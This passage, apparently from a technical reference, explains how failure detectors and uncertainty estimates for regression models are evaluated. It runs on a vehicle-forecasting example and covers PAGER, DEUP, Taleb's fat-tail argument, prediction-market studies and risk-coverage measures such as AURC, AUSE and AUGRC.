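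Assessors also tend to predict values close to the average of their training targets. For signed errors that average is near zero, so after conversion the predictions are too small, especially for the largest errors. Scatter plots for the Parkinson's data show this underestimation with all five types of base model. Unsigned targets reduce the problem, but predictions for the largest errors are still too close to the average.

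The same drift can cause false alarms instead of misses if the average lies on the dangerous side of the failure threshold. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) describes models that predict how long a planetary system will stay stable. Their uncertain predictions fall close to the average time for the unstable systems in their training data, so they label many stable systems unstable. The least accurate model's predictions varied little from that average, and it gave a false alarm on every stable system.

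The study scored assessors only by rank correlation, so its results show that logistic loss helps to put errors in order but leave open whether it gives good estimates in metres. Squaring unsigned errors doesn't change their order, so the logistic assessor has essentially the same rank correlation whether the target is simple or squared error. It scored 8 instead of 3 because the assessor trained on squared error was easier to beat.

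An assessor trained to predict logistic loss may badly underestimate the average error. Suppose that for some inputs, half of the errors are zero and half are 10m. The logistic losses are 0 and almost exactly 1, so an assessor that learns averages predicts 0.5, which converts back to an error of m. The true average is 5m. An operator with a fixed number of alarms might accept this, but a car that brakes when the predicted error passes a limit in metres would rely on an estimate that is a fifth of the true average.

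### PAGER's four risk groups

In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2024) tried to combine error size with yes/no labels. They argue that rank correlation doesn't reflect how well a detector works at different levels of risk, the weakness that predictors A and B illustrate. They also consider estimates for single outputs too unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so their system sorts outputs into four groups by expected error.

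PAGER computes two scores for each input, using a base model trained to make each prediction relative to a reference example, called an anchor. The first score, uncertainty, is how much the prediction varies when the anchor changes. For the second, non-conformity, the new input becomes the anchor, and the model predicts training examples whose answers are known. If it gets one of them badly wrong, the new input probably doesn't fit the pattern of the training data. PAGER then divides each score into low (the bottom quarter), moderate (the middle half) and high (the top quarter).

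| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | in-distribution | low risk |
| Moderate | low risk | moderate risk |
| High | moderate risk | high risk |

Once the true errors are known, four measures show how well the groups match them. Lower is better for all four.

- **Misses:** the share of outputs in the in-distribution and low-risk groups whose true error is in the top 20% of the test set.
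- **False alarms:** the share of outputs in the moderate- and high-risk groups whose true error is in the bottom 20%.
- **Confusion at low risk:** the 90th percentile of error in the in-distribution group, divided by the 10th percentile in the low-risk group.
- **Confusion at high risk:** the same ratio for the moderate-risk and high-risk groups.

The main comparison is with *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which predicts error directly. It trains a second model to predict the base model's expected loss on each input. With squared loss, this is σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², where f(x) is the prediction, μ(x) the true average and σ²(x) the noise around it. Many earlier methods instead measure how much several plausible models disagree, which misses cases where they all make the same mistake. *DEUP* subtracts an estimate of the noise, where one is available, to find where more training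 data would help. Someone deciding whether to act on an output should leave the noise in, since errors from noise can be just as harmful.

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested both systems on nine data sets, from two-dimensional test functions to drug data with 32,000 inputs. They hid part of the range of answers during training, either a gap in the middle or the top 30%. The table gives averages over the nine sets, with PAGER using the faster of its two ways of computing non-conformity.

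| | DEUP, gap hidden | PAGER, gap hidden | DEUP, top hidden | PAGER, top hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 12.1% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| False alarms | 13.6% | 6.7% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Confusion at low risk | 21.5 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 13.2 |
| Confusion at high risk | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 9.2 |

Random grouping would give about 20% misses and 20% false alarms, so both systems are clearly better than chance, and PAGER roughly halves DEUP's rates. PAGER did worse on a test function called Levy with a gap hidden, where it missed 10.9% and DEUP missed 9.3%. Its lead also shrinks when both systems get extra labelled data for calibration. On a task of estimating how far a photograph has been rotated, the extra data reduced DEUP's misses from 14.9% to 4.6% and PAGER's from 3.3% to 2.6%. PAGER's advantage is therefore largest when an engineer has no labelled examples of the new conditions.

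The confusion ratios are less impressive than the other two rows. A value below 1 would mean that neighbouring groups hardly overlap. But two groups with the same bell-curve errors would have a ratio of about 13, so an average of 11.2 could mean that the in-distribution and low-risk groups are barely separated.

### Percentiles and safety limits

PAGER's measure of misses is a form of selective risk. The accepted outputs are those in the two lower groups, the loss is 0 or 1, and the failure threshold is the error size that separates the top 20% of the test set from the rest. Because the threshold depends on the test set, a fifth of the forecasts count as dangerous even if all of them are within half a metre of the truth, and a fifth count as harmless even if all of them are more than 5 metres off. Multiplying all the errors by 100 changes none of the four measures as long as the groups stay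 the same.

The groups have a similar limitation. If PAGER divides non-conformity into quarters separately at each level of uncertainty, as its description suggests, the two upper groups always contain 37.5% of the outputs, however good the base model is. PAGER can use other cut-offs, such as the riskiest few per cent, but these are still shares of a batch. A car that judges one forecast at a time has no batch, so its engineers would have to take the cut-offs from earlier data and assume that new roads resemble the old ones.

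Thiagarajan and colleagues point out that the tolerable error varies between applications, and these percentile cut-offs let them compare methods across house prices, aircraft controls and drug data without choosing a limit for each. A safety decision does require a limit. Altieri and colleagues label failures by a fixed tolerance, so the share of failures can rise or fall with the quality of the base model. An evaluator could keep PAGER's groups but replace the top 20% of errors with all errors above 2 metres. The measure of misses would then be the share of accepted forecasts with errors above that limit, and it would fall to zero if the base model's errors never exceeded it.

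Even with a fixed limit, the measure of misses would not show how far an error exceeds that limit. The confusion ratios don't make up for this, because they leave out the worst tenth of the in-distribution group. If one forecast among a hundred in that group were off by 500 metres instead of 50, all four of PAGER's measures would be the same.

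## When yes/no accuracy and remaining error move in opposite directions

Suppose the carmaker's base model makes ten forecasts with errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 and 20 metres, and an error of 2 metres or more counts as a failure. Detector A raises alarms on the forecasts with errors of 2.1, 2.3 and 3.0 metres, and Detector B on those with errors of 0.8, 1.9 and 20 metres. The last column of the table shows the average result of placing three alarms at random.

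| | No detector | Detector A | Detector B | Three random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Misses | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.5% | 45.8% | 50% |
| Total error let through, in metres | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.8 | 22.05 |
| Selective risk, in metres | 3.15 | 3.44 | 1.26 | 3.15 |
| Generalised risk, in metres | 3.15 | 2.41 | 0.88 | 2.21 |

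A scores very well on the yes/no measures, while B scores slightly worse than random alarms. But B leaves only about a third as much error in metres as A, which does slightly worse than random alarms on this measure.

A's selective risk is higher than with no detector, because its three alarms, although correct, all remove errors below the average of 3.15 metres. Accuracy does not reflect this, since a detector that flagged the errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 20 metres would also be 90% accurate but would let through only 6.2 metres of error in total.

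### The size of the misses

Generalised risk has two parts, one from misses and one from accepted successes. With M misses, F false alarms and S correct silences among N outputs:

generalised risk = (M / N) × mean size of misses + (S / N) × mean error of accepted successes

accuracy = 1 − M / N − F / N

Here M / N is the *miss rate*, the share of all outputs that are misses.

| | Miss rate | Mean size of misses | Error from misses, per forecast | Error from accepted successes, per forecast | Generalised risk |
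|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.4 | 6.85 m | 2.74 m | 0.41 m | 3.15 m |
| Detector A | 0.1 | 20 m | 2.00 m | 0.41 m | 2.41 m |
| Detector B | 0.3 | 2.47 m | 0.74 m | 0.14 m | 0.88 m |

Both formulas contain the miss rate, but only generalised risk depends on the size of the misses. A's miss rate is a third of B's, but its one miss is eight times as large as B's average miss. B's two false alarms lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points, but they also lower its generalised risk by 0.27 metres.

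The reversal depends on the size of the largest error, which is 20 metres here. If it were x metres, A would let through x + 4.1 metres of error in total, and B would still let through 8.8. A is better by both measures when x is between 2 and 4.7. Above 4.7, B lets through less error, but A's accuracy stays at 90% and B's at 50% however large x becomes.

### Equal numbers of alarms

The comparison between A and B is fair because each raises three alarms. Suppose B kept its alarm on the 20-metre error and dropped the other two. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 70%, but its generalised risk would worsen from 0.88 to 1.15 metres. Both changes would come only from raising fewer alarms. Raising nine alarms at random would give an average generalised risk of 0.32 metres, which is lower than B's.

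If two detectors raise the same number of alarms on the same outputs, the comparison becomes simpler. Let K be the number of alarms, D the number of failures and H the number of hits. There are then D − H misses and K − H false alarms, so:

accuracy = (N − D − K + 2H) / N

generalised risk = (total error − error of the flagged outputs) / N

Only H and the total error of the flagged outputs can differ between the detectors. Accuracy, recall, precision and balanced accuracy therefore all rank the detectors by how many failures they flag, whereas generalised risk ranks them by the total error, in metres, of the outputs they flag. Selective risk gives the same ranking as generalised risk because coverage is equal.

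An evaluator can usually make the detectors raise the same number of alarms by adjusting each one's alarm threshold. If a detector only outputs yes or no, the evaluator can compare it with the same number of random alarms instead. Three random alarms in ten would flag 30% of the total error on average, while A flags 23% and B flags 72%.

### When a label is enough

Failure labels lose nothing important if errors below the failure threshold do no harm and all errors above it do the same harm. For example, if a robot fails to push a plug into a socket, it may not matter how far off it was. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb lists other yes/no cases, such as who wins an election or whether a patient survives for a given period. He excludes related quantities, such as the economic effect of the election and how long the patient lives.

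The threshold for failure also has to match the error size at which harm begins. If harm in the ten-forecast example began at 5 metres instead of 2, only the 20-metre error would be a failure. With labels based on that threshold, A's accuracy would be 60% and B's would be 80%, so accuracy would also favour B.

Labels are also enough if all failures are of similar size, because each miss then adds about the same amount of error. Suppose the largest failure is r times the smallest. If one detector has more than r times as many misses as another, its misses must add up to more error. In the example, r is about 9.5 and B has only three times as many misses as A, so the counts alone aren't enough to determine which detector's misses add up to more error.

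Finally, labels are enough on average if a detector's chance of catching a failure doesn't depend on the failure's size. The mean size of misses then tends towards the mean size of all failures, which is 6.85 metres in the example. We'd then expect A's one miss to be 6.85 metres and B's three misses to total 20.55 metres, but the actual figures are 20 and 7.4 metres. Size can also affect detection without changing the ranking, as long as it affects both detectors in the same way.

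### Heavy tails and Taleb's theorem

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. The standard mathematical case is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. A smaller a means a heavier tail. If x is an error size, doubling it cuts this probability to a quarter of its previous value when a is 2, but only to 45% when a is 1.15. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call these tails "fat" and note that the mean is finite only if a is above 1 and the variance only if a is above 2. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids "heavy tails" as ambiguous, although other writers use it for the same distributions.

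Taleb's theorem concerns a common shortcut for estimating risk. Someone who knows the probability of a loss above some threshold K may multiply that probability by K and treat the result as the expected loss from such events. The shortcut is exact only if every loss above K does the same harm, which is the step condition again. If harm is proportional to the size X of the loss, then:

true expected loss above K / (K × probability of exceeding K) = (mean of X, given that X exceeds K) / K

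Taleb shows that as K grows, this ratio tends to 1 for thin-tailed distributions and to a / (a − 1) for power laws with a above 1. For a normal distribution, the bell curve, it falls from about 1.4 when one case in 10 exceeds the threshold to 1.06 when one in 10,000 does. The result for an exact power law takes one line to derive. Once a loss has exceeded K, the probability that it also exceeds x is (K / x)ᵃ, and so:

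mean of X, given that X exceeds K = K + ∫ₖ^∞ (K / x)ᵃ dx = K + K / (a − 1) = K × a / (a − 1)

If the failure threshold is 2 metres and errors above it follow a power law with exponent a, the average failure is 4 metres when a = 2 and about 15 metres when a = 1.15. The largest failures can also make up most of the total failure error. In a large sample from an exact power law, the largest fraction q of failures makes up a fraction q^(1 − 1/a) of that total.

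| Exponent a | Average failure, as a multiple of the threshold | Failure error in the largest 1% of failures | Failure error in the largest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 46% |
| 1.15 | 7.7 | 55% | 74% |

Counting misses and measuring missed error can rank detectors differently only if some detectors miss larger failures than others. Heavy tails make such differences matter more. If a count of misses understates the missed error by a factor of 7.7 for every detector, the ranking stays the same, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy ranks detectors wrongly.

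Suppose detector C catches all failures except the largest 1%, so its recall is 99%. Detector D catches only the largest 10%, so its recall is 10%, and it raises enough false alarms to match C's total number of alarms. With an exponent of 2, C lets through 10% of the failure error and D lets through 68%, so the detector with higher recall also lets through less error. With an exponent of 1.15, C lets through 55% and D lets through only 26%, despite D's lower recall.

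### Whether a good record can be a bad sign

Taleb goes further, claiming that a good record of yes/no forecasts is "likely to be a reverse indicator" of real performance under some distributions. One of his examples is a fund that bets on calm markets. It earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement in standard deviations, and it forecasts that the average movement will be below 1. In one week the movements are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the fund gains 2. In another, the price moves by 5 on one day and doesn't move on the other six, and the fund loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is correct both times.

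This shows that a correct forecast can come with either a gain or a large loss. For the record to be a reverse indicator, a better record would have to come with a worse result. His example of risky ventures is closer to this, because successes contribute more value as they become less likely. The ventures all have the same average value, but their outcomes follow lognormal distributions (the logarithm of the outcome has a bell curve) with different amounts of uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, a venture has a 40% chance of ending above the average value, and those outcomes contribute 60% of that value. If the standard deviation is 4, the chance drops to 2% and the contribution rises to 98%.

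The same thing can happen to a failure detector if the likeliest failures are the small ones. Of the two forecasts at the start of this reference, one has a 90% chance of being 2.1 metres off and the other has a 50% chance of being 15 metres off. If each is otherwise exactly right and a detector can raise only one alarm, flagging the first gives the best expected accuracy but leaves an expected error of 7.5 metres. Flagging the second would leave 1.9 metres. Taleb's claim is therefore true for data like these, because tuning a detector for accuracy makes it worse at limiting error.

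Prediction markets offer some evidence on whether good forecasters also get good results. Traders there buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so researchers can compare a forecaster's profit with its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) shows by example that the two can disagree. In the example, an event has a true probability of 60%, and a contract that pays 1 dollar if it happens costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and the other says 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33, but it bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second is further from the true probability but bets on the event and gains 10 cents per contract on average.

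Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, tested the link between Brier score and profit on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models. They prove that a forecaster with a better expected Brier score than the market will make an expected profit if each bet is proportional to the gap between forecast and price and there is enough trading. In simulated trades, three leading models that beat the market's Brier score returned 27% to 39%. Two versions of another model scored worse than the market and still returned 17% and 7%, although the 7% could be due to chance. Returns also depended heavily on the rule for sizing bets. The same forecasts by one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 39% with proportional bets and lost the entire stake under the Kelly criterion, a formula that assumes the forecast is exactly right.

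Other results from these markets are mixed. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, for the 2024 US presidential race, forecasters ranked in the same order by profit and by Brier score, both nationally and in the battleground states. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova in which more accurate traders earned no more than others, usually because they bought after the price had moved.

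Forecasters with good scores sometimes profit and sometimes don't, but none of these studies found that better forecasters generally earn less. The studies are also a weak test of Taleb's claim, because each contract pays a fixed sum regardless of the event's size. The effect he describes can happen when likely failures are small and rare ones are large, and the market evidence gives no reason to expect it elsewhere.

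### The reply from forecasting researchers

Taleb's main opponent in this debate is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments and studies their best participants, the "superforecasters". The two once agreed on much of the subject, and in 2013 they wrote in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that yes/no bets capture most real-world exposures poorly. In 2020, Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that tournaments are the wrong tool for assessing extreme risks.

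In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments to improve its analysts' forecasts, not to assess extreme risks. The organisers therefore chose questions that would soon have an answer, about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of competing groups.

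Tetlock and colleagues also argue that anyone who warns of disasters has to trade hits against false alarms, and that better forecasters improve this trade-off wherever the threshold for raising an alarm is set. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch 84% of events raise false alarms on 67% of non-events, while superforecasters raise them on only 50%. To catch 99% of events, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms on 96% of non-events, and superforecasters on 90%. The advantage is therefore smaller for someone determined to miss almost nothing, which is Taleb's position on catastrophes. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that no government can prepare fully for every imagined threat. Choosing between threats requires judging how probable they are, even if nobody states the probability as a number.

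Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may not improve forecasts of very rare events, and that nobody has tested this. They also accept that assessing extreme losses would require a different approach, such as forecasting the whole distribution and using scores that reflect what the decision-maker could lose. Their reply therefore does not refute Taleb's theorem.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a version that holds at any threshold:

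expected loss above K = K × p(K) + ∫ₖ^∞ p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x. The first term is the shortcut, and the second is the expected amount by which losses exceed the threshold. The second term can be much larger than the first if the tail is heavy. The misses of detectors A and B split in the same way. A's single miss is 2 metres up to the threshold and 18 beyond it. B's three misses total 6 metres up to the threshold and 1.4 beyond it. A yes/no count includes only the metres up to the threshold.

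The expected loss is the probability of exceeding a threshold multiplied by the average loss when it is exceeded. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that skill at predicting this probability gives no information about the expected loss. If two forecasts would be equally far off if they failed, a detector should flag the one more likely to fail. When the size of the error varies between cases, the detector also has to take size into account.

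### The premises and their objections

The case against judging a safety system by yes/no accuracy depends on all four of these premises: harm adds up across outputs, harm grows with error size, failures vary widely in size, and a detector's chance of catching a failure depends on how large the failure is.

Total error doesn't measure harm under a safety rule that makes any breach unacceptable. If the rule forbids every accepted error above 2 metres, A breaks it once and B three times. A low average error can hide such breaches. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports on three networks that output probabilities. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the limit of 0.01. But all three failed a test on specially constructed cases, where error was measured on another scale. Their worst errors were about 0.25, or twelve times the limit of 0.02.

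A label is the right way to check a rule like this if the limit is where the harm begins. But the rule is less useful for choosing between imperfect detectors. A detector that misses one in 1,000 has about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 independent outputs without a miss. Almost every detector would fail the rule, as both A and B do here, and the carmaker would still have to decide which failure is worse. A large error can also do more harm than several small ones that add up to the same size. Taleb gives the example of bankruptcy, after which a trader can't earn anything back. Similarly, no number of good forecasts makes up for one that kills someone, and a plain sum of metres understates that harm.

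Harm may also level off, because once a forecast is wrong enough to cause a crash, a few more metres may make no difference. If harm levels off at 4 metres, the 20-metre error counts as 4, so A lets through 8.1 metres of harmful error and B 8.8. A is then the better detector by both measures. An evaluator can build such a cap into a graded loss, but has to know where to put it. Even with a cap, distance can be a poor guide to harm, for example when a large error concerns a car nowhere near the vehicle's path.

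How widely failures vary in size depends on the error scale as well as the base model. If the error is one minus an overlap score, it can't exceed 1, so with a failure threshold of 0.3 the largest failure is at most about 3.3 times the smallest. There is also a physical limit to how far a car can travel in six seconds. Taleb treats quantities with a very high ceiling, such as the number of victims of a catastrophe, as if they had no ceiling. That is reasonable when the ceiling is thousands of times the threshold, but not for an overlap score. For errors between these extremes, we have to measure how severe the failures are.

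Detectors can't be relied on to catch the largest errors, although large errors may be easier to detect. If every competent detector did catch them, the detector with the most hits would usually also let through the least error, and A would be an artificial case. But the error predictors that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested underestimated the largest errors most. A detector trained on failure labels gets the same training signal from a 2.1-metre error as from a 20-metre one, so training doesn't teach it to rank the larger error higher. A very large error may also have a cause that rarely occurs in the training data, such as a driver suddenly turning back.

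An evaluator can check this premise by reporting the mean size of each detector's misses next to its miss rate. But that mean can be very unreliable if the tail is heavy. According to Taleb and colleagues (2020), an average from a power law with an exponent of about 1.13 needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. The miss rate is easier to estimate because its precision doesn't depend on the sizes of the errors. If 1% of outputs are misses, a test with 10,000 independent outputs measures that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The same test provides only about 100 misses for estimating the mean size, and the next miss could be larger than all of them combined.

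## Curves that trade accepted outputs against their error

Detectors A and B each raised a fixed set of three alarms. When a failure predictor outputs a score instead, the number of alarms depends on the alarm level the operator sets. A carmaker that hasn't chosen a level yet can calculate coverage and risk at every possible level and plot them as a *risk-coverage curve*. Several common measures are areas under such curves or between them.

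### From a list of scores to an area

The evaluator sorts the test outputs from most to least confident, or from lowest to highest alarm score. They accept the first output and calculate the risk, then do the same for the first two, and continue until they have accepted every output. Suppose four forecasts, in order of confidence, have errors of 0, 1, 0 and 9 metres, and any error above zero counts as a failure.

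| Forecasts accepted | Coverage | Selective risk, 0/1 loss | Selective risk, metres | Generalised risk, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Selective risk falls at the third step because the forecast accepted there is correct, which lowers the average error of the accepted forecasts. Generalised risk never falls as coverage rises.

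The area under the risk-coverage curve, or *AURC*, is the average of the selective risks at all coverages. If ℓₖ is the loss of the k-th most confident output, then:

AURC = (1/N) × Σₖ (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ) / k

The AURC here is 0.33 with 0/1 loss and 0.83 metres with error in metres. Lower is better. If the scores carried no information, the AURC would on average equal the base model's mean loss, which is 0.5 with 0/1 loss and 2.5 metres with error in metres. According to Traub and colleagues, AURC is the most common measure of its kind for classifiers that can decline cases, and most of that literature uses 0/1 loss.

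### What a graded loss adds

The choice of loss matters when failures differ in size. The table compares three failure predictors that rank the same four forecasts differently.

| Errors in metres, most to least confident | AURC, 0/1 loss | AURC, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 9 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0, 9, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 2.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 9 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

The first two orders of the four forecasts have failures in the same positions, so 0/1 loss gives them the same score, although the second predictor is far more confident in the forecast with the 9-metre error. The third order is worse than the second under 0/1 loss but better when error is measured in metres.

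Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark that gives each wrong answer from a language model its own cost, prove the general case. They start by rewriting AURC as a weighted sum, in which the output at rank j has the weight αⱼ:

AURC = Σⱼ αⱼℓⱼ, where αⱼ = (1/N) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N)

The output at rank j enters the accepted set when j outputs are accepted and stays there as more are added. In a set of k outputs, each contributes 1/k of its loss to the selective risk. An output's weight in the AURC is the sum of these fractions over every set that includes it, divided by the total number of outputs. With four outputs, the weights are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.0625 in rank order. The first order therefore has an AURC of 0.271 × 1 + 0.0625 × 9, or 0.83 metres.

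Now take two failures with losses a and b, where b is larger, and put the smaller at rank r and the larger at a later rank s. Swapping them leaves a failure at both ranks, so AURC with 0/1 loss stays the same. With graded loss, the swap raises AURC by:

(αᵣ − αₛ) × (b − a)

This is always positive, because the weights decrease down the ranking. In the example it is (0.271 − 0.0625) × 8, or 1.67 metres, which is the gap between the first two rows. Lei and colleagues state their proof for an area they define, which also credits correct answers and gives rank j a weight of (N − j + ½)/N². The same swap changes that area by (s − r)(b − a)/N². Their argument applies to every measure calculated only from the ordered failure labels, including AUROC.

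The best predictor also depends on which loss is used. Lei and colleagues prove that expected AURC with 0/1 loss is lowest when the outputs most likely to be correct come first. If the loss instead reflects how bad each error is, the outputs with the lowest expected loss should come first. The two orders can differ when the most likely failures are small, as with the earlier pair of forecasts, where one had a 90% chance of being 2.1 metres off and the other a 50% chance of being 15 metres off.

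### Subtracting a perfect ranking

An AURC of 0.83 metres is hard to judge without knowing the lowest possible value. A perfect ranking would accept the four forecasts in order of increasing error (0, 0, 1 and 9 metres), which gives an AURC of 0.71 metres. The *excess AURC*, or E-AURC, is the difference between the actual AURC and this minimum. It is 0.125 metres for the first predictor in the table and 1.79 metres for the second.

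Researchers in computer vision arrived at almost the same calculation for images, where a network makes a separate estimate at every pixel. In optical flow, for example, the network estimates how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, compared ways for a network to estimate its own uncertainty at each pixel. Their error size is the distance between the estimated and true movement. They describe an older failure detector, a classifier trained to predict whether this distance would exceed a threshold. Their own networks estimate how widely the true movement could vary around the prediction.

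To score such estimates, evaluators remove the most uncertain pixels a few per cent at a time and plot the mean error of the rest as a *sparsification curve*. They draw a second curve by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first, which gives the lowest possible values. The area between the two curves is called the area under the sparsification error, or *AUSE*. Removing 30% of the pixels leaves a coverage of 70%, so a sparsification curve is a risk-coverage curve with a graded loss, drawn from right to left. AUSE is the E-AURC of that curve. Many papers first divide both curves by the mean error over all pixels, so that they start at 1. With that convention, the first two predictors in the table have AUSEs of 0.05 and 0.72.

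Traub and colleagues point out that other familiar calculations also appear in the literature under different names. The last two rows concern generalised risk, which this section covers later.

| Name | Calculation |
|---|---|
| AURC | average selective risk over all coverages |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 1 − AURC, with 0/1 loss |
| E-AURC | AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking |
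| Normalised AURC | E-AURC on a different scale |
| AUSE | E-AURC with a graded loss, often divided by the mean loss |
| AUGRC | average generalised risk over all coverages |
| Area under the error-retention curve | AUGRC |

Subtracting the minimum AURC, which gives the E-AURC, doesn't separate the failure predictor's performance from the base model's accuracy. In a large test set with 0/1 loss, a perfect ranking has an AURC of (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc), where acc is the base model's accuracy, and random scores have an AURC of 1 − acc. Random scores therefore have an E-AURC of about 0.31 if the base model is 60% accurate and 0.09 if it is 90% accurate, although they are equally useless in both cases.

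AUSE has the same weakness, which is the reason for the objection to sparsification summaries in the depth estimation study mentioned earlier. Dividing by the mean error helps if one base model's errors are all exactly half as large as another's, but not if the errors are also spread differently. Evaluators can safely compare E-AURC or AUSE between failure predictors for the same base model, since the minimum is then the same for all.

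### When a good area comes with a bad map

A method can also have a low AUSE and still do badly when a person compares its uncertainty map with a map of its errors. Nakayama, Uy and colleagues (2024), in *ProvNeRF*, make this kind of comparison for indoor scenes reconstructed in 3D from a few photographs. They estimate how uncertain each part of the reconstruction is, put maps of uncertainty next to maps of depth error, and expect the uncertain regions to have large errors.

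For example, in the discussion of rank correlation, Predictor A put the nine small errors in the right order but ranked the 50-metre error as the smallest. Predictor B ranked the 50-metre error correctly but put the other nine in reverse order.

| | Rank correlation | AURC, metres | AUSE, divided by mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.45 | 16.9 | 1.39 |
| Predictor B | −0.45 | 7.25 | 0.38 |
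| Random scores, on average | 0 | 9.5 | 0.62 |

If each error belonged to one region of a picture, B's map would look wrong in nine regions out of ten, because among those regions uncertainty would be higher where the error is smaller. B still has a much lower AUSE than A, which is the right result for a safety decision because B leaves less error than A at every coverage below 1. But a low AUSE does not show that uncertainty rises with error across the whole picture.

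Nakayama and colleagues score their uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, which is low when a method gives the true surface a high probability. On one set of rooms, their method averaged −3.05, compared with 5.47 for the best earlier method. This measure depends on the size of the predicted uncertainties as well as their order, so it penalises a method whose uncertainties are far too small everywhere. Multiplying all the uncertainties by a hundred would not change AUSE. However, negative log-likelihood requires a full probability distribution, and many failure predictors output only a score.

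### The weight of confident failures

Traub and colleagues object to AURC because a few confident failures can decide the result. Suppose a base model fails on two of six outputs. One failure predictor ranks the failures first and last in confidence, and another ranks them third and fourth. Both predictors have an AUROC of 0.5, but with 0/1 loss the first has an AURC of 0.44 and the second has an AURC of 0.26.

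The difference comes from how AURC weights failures by their rank. In a test with 10,000 outputs, a failure at the top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. More than half of that top weight comes from coverages of 1% or less, at which a car would accept almost none of its forecasts. A graded loss can make the problem worse. A single error of 500 metres would add 0.49 metres to the AURC from the top of the ranking and 0.035 metres from the middle, so the position of one output could determine which of two predictors scores better.

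Traub and colleagues found a real case when they compared two CIFAR-10 photo classifiers, each with its own confidence score. The first used DeepGamblers, which trains a network to output a measure of doubt about each answer. The second used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined answer is. DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and the higher AUROC, but its AURC was worse because of a few of its 446 failures, the ones with the highest confidence. The photographs behind such failures were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC had partly measured mistakes in the data.

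To fix this, Traub and colleagues average generalised risk instead of selective risk, which gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or *AUGRC*. If the evaluator joins the points of the curve with straight lines, an output at rank j has a weight of (N − j + ½)/N², the same weight that Lei and colleagues use for their area. The weight falls by the same amount at each step down the ranking, so a failure at the top counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. Among the 13 scores that Traub and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout score ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

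With 0/1 loss, AUGRC follows from two familiar numbers:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

Suppose two outputs are picked at random, and the alarm level is set so that the system accepts everything at least as confident as the first. AUGRC is the probability that the second output is a failure and the system accepts it. Both outputs are failures with probability (1 − acc)², and in that case the second is more confident half the time. The first is a success and the second a failure with probability acc × (1 − acc), and in that case the failure is more confident with probability 1 − AUROC.

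The formula shows how a better base model can make up for a worse failure predictor.

| Base model's accuracy | AUROC | Part from ranking mistakes | Part that no ranking can remove | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

The second system accepts less than a quarter as many failures, averaged over all coverages, even though its failure predictor has the lower AUROC. An engineer who improved the base model this way and checked only AUROC would think the system had become less safe.

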